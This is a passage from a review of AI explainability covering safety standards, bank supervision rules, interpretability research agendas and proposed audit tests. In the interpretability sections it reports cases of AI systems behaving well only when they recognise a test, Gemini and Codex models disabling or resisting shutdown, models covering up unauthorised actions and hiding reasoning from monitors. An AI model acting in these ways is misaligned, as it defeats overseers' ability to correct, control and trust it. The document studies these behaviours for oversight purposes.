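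### What a vehicle safety clause needs from an explanation

Carmakers have to assemble an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) examines what kinds of explanation such a case needs, drawing on four documents. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. AMLAS is guidance from the University of York on assuring machine learning.

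These documents state what a safety analysis must achieve but do not prescribe an explanation method. ISO/PAS 8800, for example, describes a chain in which a triggering condition activates a weakness in an AI component, causing an error that spreads through the system. Its binding clauses require the analysis to identify those errors and weaknesses. SHAP returns a ranked list of features, and even a better version of that list would not show how one event leads to the next.

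Priyadershi and colleagues turned the clauses into 19 criteria across seven stages of a system's life. For each method, they asked whether its type of output could in principle meet each criterion, even if a particular result was wrong.

| Method | Output | Criteria met | Partly met | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | Graph of causes and effects | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | Path from an effect back to its cause | 9 | 7 | 3 |
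| Counterfactual | Similar case with a different result | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | Ranked list of features | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasoning | Action, target and reason in words | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | Heat map | 2 | 3 | 14 |

To compare methods at each stage, the researchers gave 2 points for a criterion met and 1 for a criterion partly met. They then calculated the gap between the best causal method and the best other method as a percentage of the maximum possible score. Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum is 8 points. The structural causal model scored 8 and the best other method, the counterfactual, scored 3, a gap of 62.5 per cent. The gap was 50 per cent for data management and for investigating incidents. At the other four stages, causal methods had no advantage. The researchers judged that a stage needs causal methods if the gap is at least 30 per cent, a threshold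 they set themselves.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers read the word "causal". They took it to mean evidence about what would happen if someone changed a condition, rather than evidence that two things occur together. They acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. They also derived one criterion by generalising an advantage that ISO/PAS 8800 lists for Bayesian networks. These networks are graphs, so a graph was likely to meet the criterion. The conclusions hold if any single rating is raised or lowered by one step, but a different reading of "causal" could change many ratings at once. The researchers all work at NVIDIA, which makes driving systems, and they did the scoring themselves. They plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring.

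They also ran three of the methods on an NVIDIA driving model that takes in video and produces both actions and written reasons. They used 1,996 real driving clips and disturbed them in seven ways, such as adding fog or changing the brightness. The structural causal model had the right type of output, but it linked only three of the seven disturbances to changes in the car's path. With a looser statistical threshold, it also linked a fourth, fog. When they tried to infer the root cause of a failure from its later effects, they were right 30.4 per cent of the time, compared with 30.8 per cent for always guessing the most common cause.

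A simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips detected effects for all seven disturbances. This was an experiment with causal results, because Priyadershi and colleagues disturbed the clips themselves and compared the results with those from the same clips left clean. They nevertheless class it as correlational evidence that can help with screening. The comparison does not show the steps between the disturbance and the car's path, but it is a more reliable way than the fitted graph to tell whether fog changes the path.

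In one clip with altered brightness, the car's planned path deviated by 32 metres as it approached a stop signal. SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible causes, and the causal model pointed to a later symptom. SHAP is hard to judge from this example because it was applied to a statistical model that accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in path deviation.

An assessor can use the check on output type to reject unsuitable evidence before examining its quality. Unlike the safety clauses, the check also depends on the model's architecture. Grad-CAM could not run on this driving model, so a carmaker that had relied on heat maps from an older convolutional network would have needed a new method after switching to it.

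### Bank supervision in the United States

Banking supervisors treat explainability as part of model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reviewed the rules in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements that presents their own views. They found that only a few national authorities had specific guidance on model risk, and that most of this guidance covered explainability only indirectly, through duties to document and validate models.

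American regulators have since moved further from a specific requirement. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It mentions "interpretability measures" once, as one option for checking whether a model's design is sound when reviewing its theory is impractical. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

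The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the other agencies, supervises national banks. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the change and withdrew a 2021 handbook booklet. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, if a model's soundness was hard to evaluate, the booklet had called for a decision on whether the model's explainability was appropriate to its use.

A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. The exclusion depends on what a system does, not on its architecture. The guidance would cover a transformer that only sorts loan applications into risk classes, but not one that writes an assessment of each applicant, even if the two shared most of their design. The second system's written reasons would also most need testing.

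In November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for examining generative and agentic systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence". According to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), examiners can consider whether an output "can be traced to a rationale" sufficient to meet legal duties, such as telling an applicant why the bank refused credit. The framework's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the framework sets no mandatory scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier. It also creates no new requirements for banks.

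Requiring that an output be traced to a rationale would be useful if it meant showing that the rationale produced the output. But a language model can easily supply a suitable reason afterwards, and the hint tests described earlier show that such reasons can leave out what decided the answer. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the framework does recognise that one validation before launch may not be enough for systems whose outputs vary or whose behaviour changes with updates.

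### Canada's Guideline E-23

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) has taken a broader approach. Its *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers banks, insurers and trust companies and includes all AI models. OSFI added guidance on explainability throughout the guideline after institutions asked for more during the consultation.

A bank following E-23 would consider how much explainability a model needs before building it. Its development standards would then set requirements, which can vary with the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. Reviewers independent of the developers would check that the outputs are "appropriately explainable" for the intended use. At deployment, the bank would review the requirements again and pass explanations to the people who need them.

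A bank could fall short of these expectations by setting no requirement for an important model, or by using a model that fails its requirement without justifying the exception. But each bank decides what requirement is appropriate. One bank could require SHAP values that stay nearly the same for similar applicants while another accepts any list of three factors, and both could be following the process in E-23. The guideline also allows a bank to approve a model with known weaknesses if the bank has safeguards in place or can justify using it.

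### Waivers for models that banks cannot explain

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading, and that there is no universally accepted measure of their correctness. They also point out that under risk-based rules, a complex model that a bank cannot explain gets a higher risk rating, so the demand for explanations is strictest for the models that are hardest to explain.

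The paper proposes letting banks use a model that can't be fully explained if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones and its "explainability gap is limited". In return, banks would test its stability often, monitor its outputs, keep people involved and be ready to shut it down. To apply this rule, a supervisor would have to measure how far an explanation falls short, and the paper's list of limitations shows why that is difficult. Repeated testing would help with stability, but a model can give the same output every time for a reason nobody has identified.

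Some proposed safeguards do not require explanations. Banks must hold capital in proportion to their risk-weighted assets, and under the international Basel III rules the total from a bank's own models cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of the total from the standard method. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a stricter floor for complex AI models. A floor of 85 per cent, for example, would raise the total to €85 billion. This limits the damage from a model that underestimates risk, but it does not help a customer find out why the bank refused a loan.

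Other guidance names specific methods. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe a 2025 paper in which international insurance supervisors suggest that insurers could deploy complex AI provided they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME. For example, a customer might learn that driving history had a 40 per cent impact on a premium, vehicle type 30 per cent and location 20 per cent. The example omits the baseline, and as the earlier credit calculation showed, a different baseline could change both the percentages and their order. Naming SHAP without specifying how to run it therefore leaves much of the explanation undetermined.

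The closest thing to a pass-or-fail rule in the review by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues comes from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates. A firm must not consider a model bought from another company fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. Many firms would struggle to meet that condition. In a British survey, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from other companies. But the rule, as the review describes it, includes no test of full understanding.

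### Architectures, tests and thresholds compared

| Document | Architecture | Test of explanations | Threshold | Can a company fail on explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Some methods grouped by architecture | Guidance on evaluation | None it must meet | No |
| NIST IR 8312 | None | None | None | No |
| IEEE 7001 | None | Checks for specified functions | Levels 0 to 5 | Yes, if a function is missing |
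| ISO/PAS 8800 | No method tied to one | Safety analysis must identify errors and weaknesses | None for faithfulness in the clauses that Priyadershi and colleagues cite | Yes, if the analysis is missing |
| US guidance, April 2026 | None, but excludes generative and agentic AI | Interpretability measures are optional | None | No |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | None, but mainly for generative and agentic AI | Examiners may consider whether outputs are traceable | None fixed | Not under the framework alone |
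| OSFI Guideline E-23 | Any | Independent review | Chosen by the institution | Yes, against its own requirements |

Leaving architectures out of a rule helps keep it current, since a rule written for convolutional networks would have become outdated when companies adopted transformers. But it can cause problems when a company replaces one model with another. Under E-23, a change to a model's algorithm should prompt a new review, including of its explainability. The reviewers could still accept the old explanation method because it runs without errors, even though relevance maps and SHAP have behaved quite differently from one model to the next. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that existing rules do not make clear what counts as a change when an AI model updates itself as new data arrive. A bank using such a model might never trigger a review.

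## Research agendas for more reliable explanations

Standards can only require tests that researchers know how to run, and researchers disagree about what kind of understanding tests should measure. Some want a complete account of how a network works. Others want methods that solve a particular problem, such as finding out why a model misbehaved, even if most of the network stays unexplained. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from seeking a complete account to solving particular problems in 2025, and Anthropic's did the same over the following year. An essay published in October 2026 revived hopes for a complete account.

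### The open problems of reverse engineering

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, divides reverse engineering into three steps. The analyst splits a network into parts, describes what each part does, and checks the descriptions. In work on sparse autoencoders, for example, the autoencoder splits the network into features, a language model labels them, and researchers test the labels by switching features off.

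Each step has unsolved problems. Researchers have no agreed theory of which parts are the right ones, a description may miss what a part does to the output, and a convincing but wrong description may pass a weak check.

The programme assumes that a network has parts people can describe. It succeeds when those descriptions predict what happens after someone changes the network. Researchers could apply the three steps to any architecture, but most current tools were designed for transformers. Sharkey and colleagues list work on a wider range of models as an open problem.

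Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic helped write the paper. Within two years, both had announced that their teams were concentrating on other work.

### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues propose that researchers start from a real goal and choose a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for the goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had made progress towards the goal.

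Nanda and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic. In its standard tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0 per cent of the time, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model ran. Misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The team showed that the original result was misleading without needing a full account of the model. However, the direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the 8 per cent. Nanda and colleagues doubt this but recommend checking for it.

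The team blames its slow progress on sparse autoencoders in 2024 partly on the lack of such tasks. It had measured reconstruction error, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for a dictionary to be useful. The comparison with linear probes gave a clearer but disappointing result.

The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer environment and learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. They did not need to examine its activations. The explanation may not hold for other models, since the research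 organisation Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

A proxy task can mislead if researchers optimise for it too hard. A lie detector that only recognises a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test set yet miss every lie that the model plans more carefully. Nanda and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep looking for ways a method could do well on the task without achieving the goal.

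They also hold studies of very small models, such as GPT-2 small, to a higher standard, because the results may be quirks that do not generalise. Much of the evidence about circuits comes from GPT-2 small, including Mahale's 15,840 specifications, so by this standard that evidence needs a further argument before it counts for or against explanations of current systems.

The agenda assumes that the first dangerous AI systems will resemble today's language models. Nanda and colleagues admit that much of the field's work transfers poorly, and they favour topics that have stayed relevant across architectures, such as superposition. They say that deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words is extremely important, but hard to study productively while nobody knows what those models will look like. Most of the agenda's goals would therefore still apply after a change of architecture,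 but many of its proxy tasks could become obsolete.

Public funders had tied explanations to measured tasks before. The US defence research agency DARPA ran an explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021 and required its teams to test their systems on people. The experiments compared users with and without explanations on measures such as task performance and how well they could predict what the system would do. These goals were testable, but the experiments measured usefulness, which, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, does not establish faithfulness.

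### Anthropic's shorter horizon

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Models are writing down less of what they compute, so monitors that read text may miss more. This is one reason the team wants monitors that read activations. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its earlier models at solving problems without putting the reasoning into words, and Lindsey also cites OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra.

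There are also now real incidents to explain. Claude and other AI models have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model represented at the time and which features of the situation affected its decision. Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Training meant to shape Claude's character often changes its behaviour only in narrow contexts, and the team wants to understand why.

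The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of what such work can produce. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that natural language autoencoders revealed cases in which the model took a situation to be a test without saying so. The researchers checked these cases with other methods, such as changing the prompt.

The two companies use measurable tasks at different stages. Nanda and colleagues usually want one early, and allow about two weeks of free exploration before asking whether a line of work is making progress. They say Lindsey uses such tasks mainly to confirm a finding at the end, and is wary of using them to guide the research. Lindsey's approach suits the investigation of a single incident, because nobody can design a task around a cause they don't yet know.

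Planning only 18 months ahead also limits how much work is lost when architectures change. A method that takes five years to develop may be ready only after its intended target is out of use. But tools that read activations must be refitted for each new model, and a team that never plans further ahead than 18 months may spend much of its time refitting them.

### Six orientations

Barez and colleagues sort the wider field into six orientations and compare their goals, assumptions and trade-offs. The table below uses their names for the orientations. The last two columns are inferences from the evidence on testing and transfer in this field.

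| Orientation | What it studies | Evidence of success | Effect of a new architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | A specific safety problem | Better results than simpler methods on a proxy task | The problem remains, but the tools may need replacing |
| Ambitious | The complete mechanism | Descriptions that predict the effects of changes anywhere in the model | Much of the map has to be redrawn |
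| Developmental | How abilities form during training | Correct forecasts of when an ability will appear | Researchers need snapshots from the new model's training |
| Across time | What in the model's history caused a behaviour | Changing the training data changes the behaviour as predicted | Small for the data, larger for methods that rely on gradients |
| Introspective | Models' accounts of their own internals | Accounts that match independent evidence | Old checks of the accounts no longer count |
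| Automated | Any of the above, with AI doing the analysis | Findings that survive checks the AI did not control | The AI may have practised on the wrong kind of model |

Tracing a behaviour to training data may be the method of explanation least affected by a change of architecture. When Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the decisive evidence was a set of faulty training examples that anyone could read. A company that keeps its training data can search it the same way whether the model is a transformer or a Mamba. Showing that particular examples caused the behaviour is harder, because the most direct test is to retrain the model without them.

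The six orientations overlap. An automated agent can work on a pragmatic task, and a natural language autoencoder is close to introspection because the part that writes the explanation starts as a copy of the model it describes.

### Transformers trained with mostly zero weights

All of these programmes can study an existing model. Researchers can also train a model to be easier to explain. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* presents this as one of two responses to superposition; the other is to extract features after training. Barez and colleagues cover several versions, including networks with sparse features, sparse attention or sparse weights, and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which replace each weight with a learned curve.

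The sparse-weight version is the most direct attempt to make circuits smaller. In an ordinary transformer, every neuron in a feed-forward layer connects to every number in the residual stream, so even a simple behaviour can spread over thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the model to very few connections.

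The researchers trained the model in the usual way, but after every update they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Suppose a neuron's four incoming weights are 0.90, −0.05, 0.40 and 0.02 after an update, and the limit allows two non-zero weights. They become 0.90, 0, 0.40 and 0, and the next update starts from there. The limit was loose at first and tightened during training, so that many connections could be tried before most were removed. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be non-zero at once.

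The models were trained on Python code. To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still do it well, with everything else held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

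At that size, a person can follow a circuit from start to finish. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another registers which kind they are. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the position where the closing mark belongs. Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes.

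Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Making the weights sparser made circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had not been able to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and commercial language models have many billions.

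Researchers can train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, rather than replace it, and learn translations between the two models' activations. An analyst could then find a mechanism in the sparse model and test whether making the corresponding change in the ordinary model has the expected effect. Gao and colleagues report early results of this kind. But the explanation depends on the translation as well as the circuit, and a good match between the models on one task does not show that they match on others.

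Analysts should also disagree less about small circuits. Mahale found that differences in circuit size accounted for much of the disagreement in GPT-2 small. However, the 16-fold reduction depends on one way of searching for circuits. Repeating Mahale's experiment on a sparse model would show whether different defensible settings lead to the same circuit. If they did, the extra computation could be justified for a small model used in important decisions, such as one that scores loan applications.

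New architectures can stop existing explanation methods from working. Developers who build for interpretability avoid this by restricting the design to suit the explanation method, but they must forgo any cheaper or more capable design that does not meet those restrictions.

### Automated research and the problem of checking it

Fully explaining even an old model is too much work for people. GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons. If each took ten minutes to describe, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 25 years to describe them all, before looking at how they interact.

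In 2023, Nick Cammarata's project at OpenAI used a language model to describe GPT-2 XL's neurons, but it interpreted only 1.7 per cent of them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Newer systems can also choose which components to examine, run experiments and revise their hypotheses. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, for example, a Claude agent used neurons' descriptions and the passages that activated them to pick out neurons that might detect harmful text.

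An agent can produce explanations much faster than people can check them. The usual interpretability score identifies many bad labels, but labels for random networks also scored well. If one language model writes the labels and a similar one grades them, both may make the same mistakes. For instance, both might interpret a neuron as responding to legal language and overlook that all the examples came from documents with numbered paragraphs.

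Checking a random sample by hand estimates the error rate but does not identify the errors in the rest of the labels. If reviewers examine 500 of 300,000 labels and find 25 wrong, the agent has probably made about 15,000 mistakes. Unless the label "deception" was in the sample, the reviewers still cannot tell whether it is one of them.

Researchers can also hide a known answer in a model and see whether the agent finds it. This is the fairest test of an agent's overall ability, and the auditor that looked for a planted motive in Claude Haiku 3.5 usually failed it. But planted answers may be easier to find than natural ones. Nanda and colleagues point out that investigators in an earlier hidden-goal exercise had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a clever text search.

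To check an important finding, someone can change the component in question and compare the result with a prediction that the agent had to record beforehand. This check does not depend on how the agent reached its conclusion. But each claim needs its own experiment, so people would have to choose which of the agent's thousands of claims to test. Barez and colleagues therefore discuss guardrails for automated work and ways to combine it with human analysis.

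### Whether complete understanding is still worth pursuing

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the strongest recent case for the ambitious programme. In his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field gave up on single neurons too early.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an early image classifier that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers, including Cammarata, took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. It also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. He found a similar pattern in language models, where a neuron can start by responding to one thing and later respond to related things as well. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to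 "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, quotes the essay's preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open model. About 90 per cent of "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) had one main job, 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Mixture-of-experts models looked roughly similar. Cammarata estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning.

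If this is right, developers would not need expensive sparse training or a separate dictionary, because the network's own neurons would already be the right units to analyse. Cammarata also argues that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding one piece, since each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. An analyst who looks only for "deception" may miss the finer mechanisms that produce it.

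The 1.7 and 70 per cent figures for GPT-2 XL are not directly comparable, because Cammarata had much better AI tools the second time and "one main meaning" is a different criterion from the one used in 2023. The sample of 500 is large enough, with a margin of about four percentage points either way, but the criterion is a problem because a broad enough description can fit almost any set of examples. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI …*, Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. The dobermann and the snail support Cammarata's case, because they show that the V-shape description also rules things out. In *Sparse Transformer*, however, descriptions of 100 neurons predicted new passages barely better than chance. Running the same test on Cammarata's descriptions would show how much of the difference comes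 from better descriptions.

Nanda also doubts that knowing most neurons would be enough. Hindustan Times reports the argument that a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a dangerous plan when active together with a neuron for socks. Errors also compound. If an analyst can describe 90 per cent of neurons correctly, a behaviour depends on ten of them, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten descriptions are right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. Cammarata would reply that the errors are not independent, because a wrong description would clash with the correct ones around it. Nobody has yet measured how often such clashes occur.

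Critics of the practical turn worry mainly about what researchers will stop looking for. One commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain in advance how their theories would change the world, and considering only plans likely to produce results within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that methods that examine a model's internals take extra work but still have to outperform methods that skip it. It argues that research then survives by winning this comparison, whether or not it explains anything.

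Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though they disagree among themselves about how many. But they think curiosity-driven work is already over-represented because researchers enjoy it. They also reply that a proxy task can measure understanding directly. A researcher with an explanation of how a circuit works can predict the effect of changing it, and a wrong prediction counts against the explanation, however interesting it is.

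Staffing estimates give some support to their claim about the balance. Shallow Review (2025), a catalogue of AI safety research, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. However, the categories overlap, with Lee Sharkey listed in both, and the estimates predate Anthropic's announcement.

The dispute matters most for claims that a model lacks something, such as a hidden motive. An incomplete account of a model can help to explain one incident but, as with sparse autoencoders, it cannot rule out what it has missed. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, reports that Nanda sees no path to understanding models deeply and reliably. If Nanda is right, a regulator should not ask for proof of absence from these methods. If Cammarata is right, such proof might become possible,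 but only once researchers also understand the last few per cent of neurons, where a hidden motive could be.

Shone and Dunlap have begun to judge the ambitious claim by practical results. They tested whether single neurons in open models could be useful for safety work without further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Each of these neurons adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. The experts in mixture-of-experts models contain such neurons, but the original Mamba has no separate feed-forward layers, so analysts would first have to decide what to count as a neuron there.

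## Proposed requirements for explanations used as evidence

Regulators and auditors have to decide which explanations to accept before researchers agree on how much of a model anyone can understand. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 propose tests that regulators and auditors could require in the meantime.

### Five measurements of one explanation

Barez and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about a model's internals should evaluate it on five dimensions. The components in the table can be neurons, features, attention heads or whole circuits.

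| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the scores match what happens when someone changes the components? | Correlation between scores and measured effects, and the average error in size |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of inputs on which changing them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive new seeds, other reasonable settings and paraphrased inputs? | Overlap between runs |
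| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost without them and kept with them alone |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in accuracy when people predict what the model will do |

Faithfulness must be measured by both correlation and average error. Scores that are all ten times too large correlate perfectly with the real effects, and only the average error shows that they are wrong.

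For causal validity, let M be the model's performance on the behaviour:

necessity = 1 − M(components disabled) / M(full model)

sufficiency = M(components alone) / M(full model)

specificity = effect on the behaviour / total effect on it and on control behaviours

Suppose performance is 4.0 for the full model, 1.0 with a circuit disabled and 3.2 with the circuit alone. Necessity is then (4.0 − 1.0) / 4.0, or 0.75, and sufficiency is 3.2 / 4.0, or 0.80. If disabling the circuit also changes two control behaviours by 0.5 each, specificity is 3.0 / (3.0 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.75. An analyst could push specificity close to 1 by choosing controls that have little to do with the circuit, so the auditor should choose the controls.

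The protocol has five steps. The analyst defines the model, the behaviour and the criteria for success, then chooses baselines such as random directions or single neurons. Next, the analyst applies the method repeatedly with different seeds and settings and measures all five dimensions. Finally, the analyst reports every result, including failures and behaviour that remains unexplained.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies, that thresholds may be arbitrary, and that results depend on the task. The five dimensions also leave out deliberate manipulation and transfer to a new architecture. A regulator who adopted them would need to set a minimum score for each one instead of using an average, and the level would matter. A completeness threshold of 90 per cent, for example, would exclude most circuits, because a circuit typically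 explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, according to the same survey.

Barez and colleagues also want researchers to state the coverage of their claims. If an analyst examines only the highest-scoring tenth of a model's components and finds no deception circuit, they should report that result only for those components, not for the whole model.

### Checks on explanations that AI systems write

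When a language model writes the explanations, one systematic mistake can affect thousands of them. Barez and colleagues propose several safeguards. Human experts would review a random sample, for example 5 per cent, without knowing whether each explanation had been drawn at random, had been flagged by an automated check or had already passed other tests. Reviewers who knew that an explanation had passed might approve it too readily.

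Auditors also rerun the system with different settings and explainer models, and test some explanations by changing the component each one describes. They plant features designed to fool the system, measure its error rate on components with known functions, and publish that rate with the findings. Regulators treat an automated explanation as a hypothesis until it passes a human or causal check, and require a new evaluation after any fine-tuning of the model.

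A 5 per cent sample of labels can miss a rare but important mistake. Suppose a system labels 10,000 features and mislabels 20 that respond to an applicant's postcode. The chance that the sample contains none of the 20 is about 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. Reviewers should therefore also check every label that the audit's conclusion depends on.

### Audit reports with evidence from the wrong case

An audit report can reach a sensible conclusion but cite internal evidence unrelated to it. Yoo (2026) tested for this in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, using the language model Qwen 2.5 7B as the auditor. The model read a passage from a law or policy and wrote a structured report listing the issues, the relevant wording and the supporting evidence. Yoo paired each of 60 passages with ten kinds of evidence, changing nothing else, which produced 600 reports.

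Some evidence packages contained notes on the passage itself. Others contained "white-box" evidence from inside a second model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage, including labelled autoencoder features and the words that intermediate layers seemed to favour. In the shuffled control, Yoo gave the auditor white-box evidence of the same kind and format but from a different passage, without telling it about the switch.

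Human reviewers wrote their own account of each passage before seeing any reports, then scored 240 reports, covering four kinds of evidence, from 1 to 5.

| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
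| Shuffled internal evidence | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

All 60 shuffled reports scored 5 for misuse, the highest and worst possible rating. Yet 39 of them scored at least 4 for correctness, because the auditor could read the passage for itself. One passage, from Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, dealt with confidentiality and complaints. Its shuffled report scored 4 for correctness although it cited evidence about transparency from another case. Only 3 of the 39 reports included a warning that their evidence was weak, so a reader who checked only the conclusions would have missed the problem in most of them.

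The number of citations also did not indicate when the internal evidence was wrong. Reports averaged 10.13 citations with the right evidence and 9.65 with the wrong evidence. The auditor cited 93 per cent of the autoencoder labels it received when the evidence was right and 96 per cent when it was wrong.

Reports based on both kinds of evidence were the most useful. But the combined packages averaged about 23 items, compared with 3 for the notes alone, so it is unclear whether the combination or the quantity helped.

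The experiment shows little about whether internal evidence helps people audit a model, because the question was what a passage required and the passage itself contained the answer. Yoo also used only one small auditor model and did not test whether the shuffled evidence would fool human auditors. The control is still easy to adopt. A regulator could require a company that writes audit reports with AI to redo some of them with evidence from another case. If the conclusions and stated confidence stay the same, the evidence was not supporting them.

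### Claims that a model lacks a property

Some regulators want assurance that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that testing a model's behaviour cannot provide that assurance. A model that conceals an objective during every test produces the same record as a model without one, so more tests of the same kind would not distinguish them.

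*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives a general version of this argument. If two explanations fit all the available evidence equally well, no procedure that uses only this evidence can be guaranteed to choose the true one. Regulators must then either justify an assumption that rules one out or obtain new evidence. In the earlier example of two models that relied on features A and B, a record in which the features differed would be new evidence.

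For 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, Seth and Sankarapu compared the access that the safety claims require with the access that independent testers can usually get. They call the difference the "audit gap". In each of their seven main cases, the available access was insufficient for at least one claim. The comparison rests partly on their own judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 documents against the primary legal text. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as a limit on bias.

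They propose a voluntary pilot in which a company claims that its model reliably does something in a stated context, such as refusing to help make biological weapons. Alongside ordinary test results, the company supplies three kinds of internal evidence:

- a linear probe that detects the relevant prompts from the model's activations
- an experiment that identifies components whose removal reduces refusals
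- a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit appeared during safety training.

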